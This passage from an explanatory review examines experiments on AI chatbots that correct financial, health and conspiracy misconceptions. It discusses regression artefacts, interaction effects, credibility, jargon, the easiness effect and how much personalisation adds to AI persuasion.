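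Ross and colleagues predict the final rating in their first study and the change in rating in the other two. The slope of 0.50 in the first study's table therefore corresponds to -0.50 in the later studies' tables, where negative numbers mean correction.

A negative slope in the model for the change is not evidence that persuasion works better on strong believers. Clifton and Clifton give a formula for the correlation between the change and the initial rating:

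$$\text{corr}(\text{Change}, \text{Initial}) = \frac{r \, s_F - s_I}{\sqrt{s_I^2 + s_F^2 - 2 r \, s_I s_F}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the initial and final ratings, and $s_I$ and $s_F$ are their standard deviations. If the standard deviations are equal, the formula gives -0.5 when $r$ is 0.5, and -0.71 when $r$ is 0, as it would be if people answered at random both times. Doctors see the same effect when patients with the highest initial blood pressure show the largest falls, and might wrongly conclude that a drug works best for those patients.

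A simpler analysis would compare the average change in each arm without adjusting for initial ratings. Clifton and Clifton advise against this because one arm may start higher by chance and then fall further. Adjusting for the initial rating also tends to make the estimate more precise. According to *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, in large samples the variance of the estimated effect is $1 - r^2$ times what it would be in an analysis of final ratings alone, where $r$ is the correlation between initial and final ratings. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a quarter.

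Adjusting for initial differences matters most when the groups were not randomly assigned. *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* explains that comparing the average change in such groups mixes the effect of interest with differences that existed at the start. This problem affects the comparison of more and less confident investors in the first financial study, where the gap grew from 17 to 23 points after adjustment.

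### An effect that depends on where a person starts

Both models assume that the treatment has the same effect at every initial belief. To find out whether it does, researchers add an interaction, a term that multiplies the treatment by the initial belief:

$$\text{Change}_i = a + k \times \text{Initial}_i + c \times \text{Treatment}_i + d \times (\text{Treatment}_i \times \text{Initial}_i) + \text{error}_i$$

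In the comparison arm, $\text{Treatment}_i$ is 0, so the predicted change is $a + k \times \text{Initial}_i$. In the treatment arm, the predicted change is this plus $c + d \times \text{Initial}_i$. The coefficient $c$ is therefore now the effect of the treatment on someone whose initial belief is 0, rather than the average effect.

In the second financial study, $k$ is -0.13 for people who did the distractor task. For the corrective chatbot, $c$ is -14.35 and $d$ is -0.60, so its effect in points of correction is

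$$14.35 + 0.60 \times \text{Initial}_i$$

The 14.35 has a standard error of 9.15 and is not statistically reliable. Someone who read only that row of the table might conclude that the chatbot barely works, even though the same table gives an effect of about 49 points when the interaction is left out. The two results are compatible because 14.35 is the estimate for someone who started at 0, and the average participant started at +56. To avoid this misreading, researchers can subtract the average initial belief from everyone's rating before they fit the model, which is called centring. *Repeated measures ASCA+ for analysis of longitudinal intervention studies* mentions centring as a remedy for coefficients that describe an implausible starting value. In the financial study, it would change $c$ to about -48.

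The next table applies the regression to three initial beliefs. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Initial belief | Fall after the distractor task | Extra correction from the chatbot | Final rating with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 5 | 26 | -12 |
| +56 | 10 | 48 | -2 |
| +100 | 16 | 74 | +10 |

The extra correction almost triples as initial belief strength rises from +20 to +100. The estimated slope has a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.95, so the increase is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Ross and colleagues conclude that the chatbot is most effective when people hold their misconceptions most deeply.

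The final ratings suggest that strong believers move further because they start further from neutral and the chatbot brings nearly everyone close to it. People who start 80 points apart end only about 22 points apart. As a share of the initial rating, the chatbot's extra correction is smaller for strong believers, falling from 132% at +20 to 86% at +56 and 74% at +100.

The interactions with initial belief strength were small and unreliable for both the chatbot that only discussed the misconception (-0.11) and the people who wrote out their reasons (-0.05). Neither condition had an effect on average, and there is no sign that either had a large benefit for strong believers.

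### What an untreated arm adds

Within the corrective arm alone, the slope is -0.73, the sum of the distractor arm's slope (-0.13) and the difference between the arms (-0.60). Without the distractor arm, Ross and colleagues could have attributed that whole slope to the chatbot, although nearly a fifth of it appears when nobody argues with the participants. They would also have attributed to the chatbot the 10 points that an average rating loses without any correction.

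Ross and colleagues couldn't have taken the size of this drift from another experiment, because it differs between studies. In *Just the Facts*, ratings fell by 1.4 points out of 100 among people who talked about an unrelated subject. In the health study by Ballot and colleagues, belief rose by 0.8 points in the control group and fell by 7.1 among people who discussed their theory with the chatbot. The drift in the financial study was larger, even after allowing for its longer scale. One likely reason is that Ross and colleagues chose the highest of each person's ten ratings, whereas participants in *Just the Facts* named one theory themselves and rated only that.

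Because the third financial study has no untreated arm, it is unknown how much of the -0.65 slope in its matched arm would have appeared without a chatbot. But drift should be similar in every arm, so the study can still provide evidence on whether the advantage of matching depends on initial belief.

### Uneven scatter, different topics and yes-or-no outcomes

Ordinary standard errors assume that people's results scatter equally widely around the regression line in every arm, which is unlikely here. Most ratings probably changed little after the distractor task, while a conversation with the corrective chatbot might move one person's rating by 100 points and another's not at all. Ross and colleagues therefore use robust standard errors (HC3), which allow the scatter to differ between arms, for their second and third studies. The robust standard error is 5.0 points for the corrective arm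 and 3.4 for the discussion arm.

In the first study, each participant contributed two results, one for the misconception and one for the neutral statement. Someone who is easily persuaded may change their beliefs a lot on both, so the two results carry less information than results from two separate people. The regressions therefore cluster standard errors by participant.

Misconceptions also differ in how strongly people hold them. In the second study, the average initial belief was +50 for the claim that all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable and +73 for the claim that trading without a commission costs nothing. If one arm had more people whose misconception was easy to correct, its chatbot would look more effective than it was. Question fixed effects address this by giving each misconception its own baseline, so the regression compares people who discussed the same one. Adding them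 only changed the estimated effect of the corrective chatbot from 48.6 to 49.1 points. The published regressions for the third study don't include question fixed effects.

Ross and colleagues model entrenchment, coded as 1 (yes) or 0 (no), with a linear probability model, which is an ordinary regression applied to a yes-or-no outcome. A coefficient of 0.168 means that entrenchment was 16.8 percentage points more common. This kind of model can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%. They report that a logit model, which cannot, gave the same pattern.

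When Ross and colleagues add initial belief to this regression, the rate of entrenchment falls by about 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in initial belief. Part of this decline must come from the measure, which can't register entrenchment near the top of the scale, so we can't infer from the decline that strong believers are safer from a bad conversation.

### Where the advantage of matching shrinks

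For the third study, Ross and colleagues used the matched arm as the reference and added interactions for both mismatched arms. In points of correction, the matched arm's advantage over the below-level arm is

$$1.36 + 0.49 \times \text{Initial}_i$$

The table shows what this means for weak, average and very strong believers.

| Initial belief | Correction, matched | Correction, below-level | Advantage of matching | Rough 95% interval |
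|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 32 | 21 | 11 | -10 to 32 |
| +50 | 52 | 26 | 26 | 12 to 40 |
| +100 | 84 | 34 | 50 | 20 to 80 |

The intervals are approximate because the paper does not report how the errors in the two coefficients are related. They assume that the estimate for an average believer is as precise as in the regression without interactions. For someone who starts at +20, the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage larger than the study's average.

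The interaction has a p-value of 0.072 and an interval from about -0.04 to 1.02. At the lower end, the advantage of matching would be much the same for everyone. At the upper end, it would grow by 10 points for every 10 points of initial belief. Ross and colleagues call the effect of mismatching "largely homogeneous" across initial beliefs, but the data are too imprecise to support that description. They also say that below-level explanations may work less well for people with stronger initial beliefs, which the data support only weakly.

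The Akaike information criterion (AIC) shows the same pattern. It measures how well a regression fits, with a penalty for every extra term, and lower is better. Adding the interactions lowered the AIC from 7277 to 7260 in the second study but only from 3023 to 3022 in the third, where the better fit barely outweighed the penalty for the extra terms.

If the pattern is real, the advantage of matching may be smaller in points for weak believers mainly because they have less belief to lose. An investor at +20 is already close to neutral, so one explanation could beat another by 50 points only if it left her firmly opposed to the misconception or the other strengthened her belief in it. As a share of initial belief, the advantage in the table is about the same for weak and strong believers, at 56% for +20, 52% for +50 and 50% for +100.

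In practice, points probably matter more. Someone who starts at +20 ends at about -1 with a below-level explanation and about -12 with a matched one, so she no longer believes the misconception in either case. Someone who starts at +100 ends at about +66 with a below-level explanation and still firmly believes the misconception, but ends at about +16 with a matched one.

The slopes of the individual arms also resemble those in the second study. The below-level arm's slope is -0.16, close to the -0.13 after the distractor task, and the matched arm's is -0.65, close to the -0.73 for the corrective chatbot with ordinary plain language. A below-level explanation may lower everyone's rating by a similar amount, perhaps 15 to 20 points beyond the usual drift, while a suitable explanation may bring most people near neutral wherever they start. This is only a hypothesis, because it compares people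 from separate experiments.

The above-level arm shows no such pattern. Its estimated lead over the matched arm is 13 points at +20 and 8 points at +100, and the interaction is close to zero (p = 0.84). But the interaction's interval is even wider than the below-level arm's, so a substantial interaction in either direction remains possible.

### Why interactions need so many people

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* why results like this are so often unclear. In an experiment with two arms and equal numbers of weak and strong believers, the average effect compares one half of the participants with the other. The interaction is the difference between the effects among weak and strong believers, so each of the four averages used to calculate it comes from only a quarter of the participants, and its standard error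 is twice that of the average effect.

Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when a treatment works by 15 points in one group and 25 in the other. Since the interaction's standard error is also twice as large, the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment would need 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect. If the effects in the two groups were 10 and 30 points, it would need four times as many, and if they were 0 and 40, the original sample would be enough.

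The third financial study fits this arithmetic closely. If its participants' initial beliefs roughly followed a bell curve, the half with stronger beliefs started about 50 points above the other half on average. The advantage of matching would then differ between the halves by about 25 points, with a standard error of 13.5. The average advantage is similar, at 26 points, but its standard error is only 7.1. To estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect, relative to its size, Ross and colleagues would have needed about 1,100 people, four times their 283. If the true interaction is half as large as their estimate, they would have needed about 4,500.

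Small studies also tend to exaggerate the interactions they find. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such an interaction reaches statistical significance, the estimate is more than three times too large on average. The 0.49 in the financial study fell just short of significance, so the figure of 50 points at +100 could easily be an overestimate. The relevance filter and the eligibility rule, which left different kinds of people in each arm, make that figure more doubtful.

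### Why other experiments give different answers

The first financial study found no interaction. The difference in belief change between conversations about a misconception and about a matter of taste varied by only 0.12 per point of initial belief (p = 0.452). But unlike in the second study, participants talked to a chatbot about both statements. If the chatbot also argued against their tastes, strong opinions may have fallen further in both conversations, and the interaction would measure only the difference between two similar slopes. The slope of belief change on initial belief was -0.50 in the conversation about taste, much steeper than the -0.13 after the distractor task.

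The first study's regression also fits poorly with the paper's other figures. Combined with the 30-point gap between the two conversations, its coefficients imply that the neutral statements started at about +16 on average, but the paper's table of initial beliefs lists them at about +55. Unless Ross and colleagues can explain the difference, the missing interaction in this study deserves little weight.

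Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts* is a better comparison because it had a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Relative to that group, discussing a conspiracy theory with the chatbot lowered belief by 14.1 points among people one standard deviation below the average initial belief, and by 12.3 points among people one standard deviation above it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.559), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no interaction by about ten to one.

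The sample might explain this, since it included only people who rated their theory at 50 or more, with an average rating of 81. Choosing participants by their score on a variable narrows its range and makes an interaction harder to detect, according to *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) has the opposite limitation, because its participants named a theory they were unsure about, which leaves few strong believers to study.

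But the financial studies also followed up only beliefs that people agreed with. Initial beliefs had a standard deviation of 32 points on a 200-point scale in the second financial study and about 15 points on a 100-point scale in *Just the Facts*, so they varied about as much relative to the length of the scale. In the conspiracy experiment, each extra point of initial belief changed the correction by -0.06 points, with an interval from about -0.25 to 0.14. This doesn't overlap with the financial chatbot's interval of 0.25 to 0.95, so chance and a narrow range of initial beliefs are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

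Conspiracy beliefs and financial misconceptions may really differ. The weaker believers in *Just the Facts* started about 16 points above neutral, so a 14-point reduction removed most of their belief. The stronger believers started about 46 points above neutral, so a 12-point reduction removed only about a quarter of theirs. Strong financial misconceptions were corrected almost as completely as weak ones. This would fit Ross and colleagues' view that financial mistakes are easier to correct than conspiracy beliefs, but the experiments also used different models and prompts.

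People can also rate a belief highly without being deeply attached to it. Costello and colleagues asked people how important their theory was to their understanding of the world. The conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among those who called it very or extremely important and by 14.7 among the rest. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112), but the larger of the two 2024 experiments shows the same pattern more clearly (p = 0.001). Ross and colleagues asked how far people agreed with a misconception, not how much it mattered to them, so an investor could rate her agreement at +100 for a statement she had never thought about before.

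### A chatbot that corrects itself

A result in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) appears to support the second financial study. Sen and Lee had 120 people make small talk with Drew, a friendly chatbot, about topics such as favourite food. Drew then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and they rated their belief in it from 1 to 7. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page, and rated their belief again.

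All three corrections worked about equally well, lowering belief by 2.6 to 3.0 points. People rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.6 out of 7) than when the correction came from elsewhere (4.8), and also as more expert. People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction. That finding is fragile because the analysis had about 34 people per group.

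People who had believed the false claim more strongly changed their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.50. This held for all three corrections, and the pattern did not differ reliably between them (p = 0.488). However, someone who starts at 2 on this scale can fall by only 1 point, while someone who starts at 7 can fall by 6. The formula from Clifton and Clifton also gives a correlation of this same strength if initial and final ratings vary equally and correlate at 0.5. Since everyone received a correction, Sen and Lee can't separate this kind of artefact from a real effect. People who readily believed Drew's claim may also readily believe other things they read, including corrections.

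### When strong believers seem harder to move

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, found the opposite, that strong believers shifted less. Their 304 American participants each judged 24 statements. Half were factual claims, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and half were opinions from an online debating forum. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 100 and could not choose 50, so they had to take a side. They then read a reply from an AI and rated the statement again, with their first answer marked on the slider.

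The replies came in six versions, with either one fact and one source or several of each, and a hesitant, neutral or very confident tone. The AI was always right about factual claims, though participants didn't know this. It agreed with the participant on opinions half the time.

Wu and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI:

$$\text{shift}_i = s_i \times (\text{Final}_i - \text{Initial}_i)$$

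where $s_i$ is 1 if the AI supported the statement and -1 if it opposed it. A person who starts at 70, reads a reply against the statement and ends at 40 has shifted by 30 points. She has also switched sides, which the researchers counted separately.

On average, people shifted by 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. More detailed replies shifted people further and made more of them switch sides. A neutral tone produced the largest average shift, 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for a very confident tone and 10.6 for a hesitant one. Very confident replies didn't reliably make more people switch sides than hesitant ones did. In 19% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, partly because some had misunderstood which side the AI was on.

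Stronger initial beliefs went with smaller shifts (a coefficient of -3.11, presumably per standard deviation). The measure of shift may explain much of this. The AI agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the opinion trials and 63% of the factual ones. When it agrees, someone who starts at 95 can move only 5 points further in its direction, while someone at 60 can move 40. When it disagrees, the person at 95 has more room to move. The regression adjusts for whether people thought the AI agreed with them, but it estimates a single slope for initial belief across trials with agreement and disagreement. Only the trials with disagreement resemble a correction, so a separate slope for them would be the right comparison with the financial studies. The study also had no group that rated the statements twice without reading a reply.

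Strong believers also switched sides less often. This is easier to interpret, because someone at 95 has to move more than 45 points to cross the middle of the scale, while someone at 55 has to move just over 5. The result is compatible with the second financial study, where the regression predicts that the chatbot moves one person from +20 to -12 and another from +100 to +10. The strong believer moves almost three times as far, but only the weak believer ends up rejecting the misconception. Strong believers therefore seem easier to persuade when measured by points moved, but harder when measured by how often they switch sides.

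## Why an explanation pitched too low might persuade less

The third financial study measured how far beliefs moved in each arm but did not test why below-level explanations did so badly. Users may have lost trust in a chatbot that talked down to them, or they may have had trouble following its argument. Another possibility is that simplifying the wording removed facts from the argument. If trust is the problem, a chatbot has to sound competent to each user, but if missing facts are the problem, it can use simple words with everyone as long as it keeps the facts.

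### Credibility

Ross and colleagues think the likely reason is perceived credibility, meaning how convincing, competent and agreeable the user finds the chatbot. For example, an investor who asks about shares and gets a story about bike shops may notice that the answer is too basic for her, conclude that the chatbot knows little about finance, and give its arguments less weight. If this is right, explanations below the user's level should be rated poorly and do little to correct false beliefs, while those above it should do no harm, and the third study found both.

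The statistical evidence comes from the first study, where everyone got the same plain style and people who ranked themselves higher as investors changed their minds less. Ross and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of that difference ran through credibility. The method combines two regressions:

$$\text{Credibility}_i = a_0 + a \times \text{Level}_i + \text{error}_i$$

$$\text{Correction}_i = b_0 + b \times \text{Credibility}_i + c \times \text{Level}_i + \text{error}_i$$

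The level is the participant's self-rating from 1 to 7, and both regressions adjust for initial belief. Credibility is the participant's rating of the finance chatbot minus her rating of the chatbot that discussed a matter of taste with her, which removes the influence of any general habit of rating chatbots generously. The product $a \times b$ is the part of the effect that occurs through credibility, and $c$ is the rest.

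Credibility fell by 0.176 points for each step up the seven levels, and each extra point of credibility went with about 12 more points of correction. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 2 points of correction per level, which the paper reports as 2.01. This is about a third of the total decline of 6.31 points per level, leaving 4.31 points that credibility doesn't account for. The 2.01 estimate has a standard error of 0.88, so the true figure could be close to zero or almost twice as large.

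Even that third is weak evidence about causes, because participants rated the chatbot after the conversation. Someone who has just gone from +60 to -10 has more reason to call the chatbot convincing than someone who is still at +60. The regressions would give the same numbers whether the rating affected persuasion or persuasion affected the rating. The two measures also overlap, because "convincing" is one of the three qualities in the credibility score, and asking whether a chatbot was convincing is close to asking whether it changed your mind. A good argument could also raise both the rating and the correction without either causing the other.

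The below-level chatbot's poor ratings in the third study have the same weakness. Ross and colleagues conclude that these ratings probably explain why the chatbot corrected false beliefs less effectively. But if the chatbot's arguments were poor, users would have changed their minds less and rated it lower, whatever they thought of its tone.

Even if each point of credibility does cause 12 points of correction, the ratings in the below-level arm would have to be about 2.4 points lower than in the matched arm, on a scale from 1 to 7, to produce the whole difference of 28.7 points. The paper gives p-values for the differences in ratings but not their size, so nobody outside the research team can check whether the gap was that large.

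### Lowering trust before the conversation

Better evidence comes from experiments that change what people think of a chatbot before they talk to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus view. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the opposing political party. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

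Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest message. The message made the drop 28% smaller (95% interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who dropped the misconception entirely, from 34% to 22%. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, being persuaded can't have caused the difference in trust.

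A more general warning can reduce persuasion even more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Overall trust in generative AI did not fall detectably, so people seem able to discount one conversation without losing trust in the technology. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when a chatbot corrects factual beliefs.

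Changing only the chatbot's label has had mixed results. Boissin and colleagues told some people that they were talking to an expert and others that they were talking to an AI, and the correction worked about equally well in both groups. But Ballot and colleagues found that belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by 13.8 points relative to a control group when people thought they were debating a human, and by 7.9 when they knew it was an AI. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral, but they did so after the debate, so this rating has the same problem as the financial ratings.

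These experiments show that distrust can weaken a correction, but they mostly concern bias. A chatbot that talks down to an investor seems ignorant rather than biased. The correction in the below-level arm was about 53% smaller than in the matched arm. For credibility to explain that whole gap, childish language would have to weaken a correction nearly twice as much as the strongest message about political bias did. That is possible, but it seems more likely that credibility explains only part of the gap.

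Transcripts could help to settle this. After the strongest bias message, DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants wrote more, argued more and showed little sign of giving up on the conversation. If talking down has a similar effect, the below-level transcripts should contain more counterarguments than the matched ones. More people sent at least three on-topic messages in the below-level arm than in the matched arm, but the same was true of the above-level arm, where nothing suggests a loss of trust.

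### Comprehension

In the third study, above-level explanations changed participants' beliefs the most and below-level explanations changed them the least. This contradicts the prediction that easier explanations work better, which we might make because people can only weigh reasons they understand.

A looser version of the idea is still plausible, because an argument in simple words can be hard to apply. An investor who asks about index funds and reads about two shops selling the same cereal has to work out that the boxes stand for funds and the prices for fees, when she might have understood "expense ratio" straight away. The ban on financial terms could therefore have made the below-level argument harder for her to follow.

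The explanations in the above-level arm may have been easier to follow than their vocabulary suggests. Users could ask what a term meant, and the chatbot had instructions to answer questions directly. They could also skip the terms and still take in the conclusion.

Ross and colleagues suggest that technical language had two opposite effects, making the argument harder to understand but the chatbot more credible, and that these cancelled out. Research on jargon supports some of this. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations they tested were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. One said that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can produce light. Others were complete, setting out each step between cause and effect.

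The researchers then either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with jargon. The table shows how much each change affected people's ratings, which averaged between about 3 and 5 for the plain explanations.

| Explanation | Jargon | Change in satisfaction | Change in comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added | +0.68 | No reliable change |
| Circular | Replaced plain words | +0.40 | -0.48 |
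| Complete | Added | No reliable change | -0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain words | -0.39 | -0.83 |

Jargon made bad explanations more satisfying even when it made them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical terms fill it. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so readers can't have been learning from the words. When people had to explain the phenomenon themselves, they became less satisfied with the jargon versions and slightly more satisfied with the plain ones.

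Jargon also made the source seem more expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete. This fits the suggestion by Ross and colleagues, but the competence ratings in their own study don't. Users in the above-level arm rated the chatbot about as competent as users in the matched arm did, though the matched chatbot mostly used much plainer language. If the technical style had made the chatbot seem more expert, users in the above-level arm should have rated it more competent.

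The small difference in beliefs doesn't show that two opposing effects cancelled out either. It could also arise if neither effect existed, and the above-level arm may really have done better than the matched one. Cruz and Lombrozo's work suggests that jargon might explain such an advantage. A reply of three or four sentences leaves gaps in the argument, and a beginner may assume that a term like "factor loadings" fills them. Researchers could check by asking users to put the argument into their own words before they rate the belief again. If the above-level correction depends on that assumption, its effect should shrink more than that of the matched correction.

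### Content

If a correction's effect depends on the facts and reasons the user receives, the ban on financial terms could have weakened it by removing some of those facts and reasons. On this account, the above-level chatbot, which had no forbidden words, should have done at least as well as the matched one, and it did.

Experiments that varied the content of replies provide direct support for this explanation. The conspiracy conversations were less persuasive when the AI was barred from using evidence, but shortening its replies did no detectable harm. Wu and colleagues also found that more detailed replies persuaded people more. The facts in a reply therefore seem to matter more than its length. In an earlier summary of the conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues report that participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, though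 people don't always know what changed their minds.

However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which limits on length made a model less persuasive. The chatbots in the third financial study all had the same length limit, so the limit alone can't explain why one did worse, but it probably reduced the below-level chatbot's persuasiveness the most.

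Missing content would also explain the poor ratings, since a user who learns little from a chatbot can fairly call it less useful and less competent. The ratings therefore don't show whether low credibility or missing content makes the explanations less persuasive. The two may also reinforce each other, with thin answers reducing users' trust in the chatbot and lower trust making its answers even less persuasive.

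The content explanation has two problems. First, nobody has counted the facts in the below-level replies, and the chatbot had the finance professors' reasons in its prompt, so it may have put more of them into plain words than the ban would lead us to expect. Second, the explanation doesn't easily account for the smaller corrections among better-informed people in the first study, though a plain reply may have contained fewer facts that were new to them. A knowledgeable investor may need better evidence, and more sophisticated explanations may be able to include more of it.

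### The same facts in three registers

To separate level from content, an experiment has to change the wording but keep the facts the same. Suppose a participant believes actively managed funds, whose managers try to pick winning stocks, tend to earn higher returns. The case against this belief requires three facts. Investors as a group earn what the market earns. When one manager beats the market, other investors must therefore trail it. Managers also charge for their work.

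A technical version might say that active management is zero-sum before costs, so the average active fund must underperform by its expenses. A version in the language of the financial news might say that professional managers can't all beat the market, and that their higher fees leave the average investor with less than a cheap index fund would. The same facts also fit into words that the below-level prompt would allow:

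> Some people pay an expert to pick which companies will do best. But the experts can't all do better than everyone else, because when one wins, somebody else has to lose. They all charge for their work, so people who pay them end up with less on average.

Researchers could write such messages in advance and have raters confirm that each version includes every fact. Fixed messages would be less realistic, but in the conspiracy experiments a single message had most of the effect of a full conversation. Participants who rank themselves as average investors would be the best group to start with, because both extremes are far from their level. A fourth version could use simple words and leave out some of the facts, as the below-level chatbot may have done.

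Each explanation predicts a different pattern of correction for these investors, compared with the version in the language of the financial news:

| Explanation | Simple words, all the facts | Simple words, some facts missing | Technical words, all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Weaker | Weaker | As strong or stronger |
| Comprehension | As strong or stronger | As strong or stronger | Weaker |
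| Content | As strong | Weaker | As strong |

Credibility and content could well both matter. The experiment would show this if the simple version with all the facts persuaded somewhat less than the version in ordinary financial language, but much more than the one with facts missing. It would also show how much each factor contributes. As a further check, the experimenters could tell half of the participants in advance that the writer uses simple words with everyone. If talking down persuades less because the writer seems ignorant, that notice should remove much of the effect.

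### When easier text persuades more

Research on popular science seems to contradict the financial study. Psychologists have repeatedly found an easiness effect, in which non-experts agree more with a scientific claim when the text supporting it is easy to read. After reading an easy text, non-experts also become more confident in their own judgment and feel less need to ask an expert.

Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) showed this with real articles in *When science becomes too easy*. As Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 Germans imagined that a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read an article about it from either the popular press or a publication for medical experts. Readers found both kinds credible, but those who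 read the popular articles agreed more with the claims and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

There are two common explanations. Readers who understand a simple text may decide that the subject is simple too and that they can judge it without help. Text that is easy to process may also feel more familiar, and people tend to take familiar statements as true.

A similar effect appears in video. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), 179 students watched short animations about psychological research, narrated from either a scientific abstract or a plain-language summary. They rated the plain versions as more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and felt more able to evaluate the research after watching them (3.52 against 3.11). The plain versions did not make them reliably more willing to decide without further information. A video warning students about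 the easiness effect beforehand made no detectable difference.

Simple language does not always make a text more credible, though. The same paper reviews evidence for a "scientificness effect", in which references and details about methods make a text more credible. In direct comparisons of this effect with that of easy language, one experiment found that only the scientific features mattered, while another found that easy language could make up for their absence, particularly when the material was not very complex.

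Whether the reader already agrees with the text also matters. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) recruited 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read two short texts attributing climate change to human activities, such as methane emissions, and two attributing it to natural causes, such as changes in the sun. One text in each pair used everyday words and the other used technical terms.

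When a text fitted their belief, students agreed more with the easy version, found its author more credible, and were more willing to rely on their own judgment and less eager to consult an expert after reading it. When a text contradicted their belief, none of these differences appeared. The experiment had only 43 students, so it could have missed a small effect. The evidence that prior belief changed the effect of an easy text was borderline for agreement (p = 0.066) and stronger for the author's credibility (p = 0.003).

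A correction always contradicts what the user believes, so on this evidence simple language should give it no special advantage. That would help explain why the above-level financial chatbot did no worse than the matched one. But the students in the climate experiment held correct beliefs, and people may respond differently when a text contradicts a mistaken belief.

"Easy" also means different things in the two lines of research. A newspaper article on health is about right for an ordinary adult, and a digest for doctors is too difficult. The popular science experiments therefore compared something like matched explanations with above-level ones, and did not test text far below the reader's level. Their results are consistent with the below-level chatbot's poor performance. They conflict with the above-level chatbot's apparent lead over the matched one, but that lead is uncertain.

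Content could account for the rest of the difference. Plain-language summaries describe a study's purpose, methods and findings without technical terms, so they are still fairly complete, but the below-level chatbot had to avoid naming its subject. If this explains the different results, a simple explanation that keeps all the facts should correct an average investor's mistake about as well as a technical one.

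The easiness effect may be more of a problem when a chatbot agrees with a misconception, because the user then gets simple text that fits what she already believes. In the climate experiment, that was the combination that raised both agreement and self-reliance. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler warn that simple accounts could strengthen people's mistakes this way. The neutral chatbot in the second financial study also had instructions to use simple language, and more than a quarter of its users came to believe their misconception more strongly. The study didn't test a neutral chatbot that used technical language, so it can't show whether the simple style contributed.

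## What tailoring adds to AI persuasion, and what it can cost the user

In the third financial study, explanations matched to the user's level corrected misconceptions about twice as much as explanations below it. Other kinds of tailoring usually add far less, but most researchers compare a tailored message with an ordinary one. Ross and colleagues compared theirs with one they had deliberately made unsuitable, so their result is less surprising than it looks. It is also concerning, because a chatbot that persuades better by adapting to its users can do so whether or not it is right, and users can't see what it would have told someone else.

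### How much a chatbot gains from knowing the user

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

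Some of the models had information about the user. In the simplest version, the prompt contained her first rating and her explanation of it. In the others, the researchers added nine details such as age, gender and party, and used them to train either the model itself or a second model that picked the most promising of several replies. Conversations without personalisation had an effect of 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

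Other changes mattered more, as the table shows. The last column divides each gain by the effect without the change.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 | 5% |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 27% |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 | 32% |
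| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 | 6% |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 41% |

The instruction to use facts and evidence also worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their experimental conditions.

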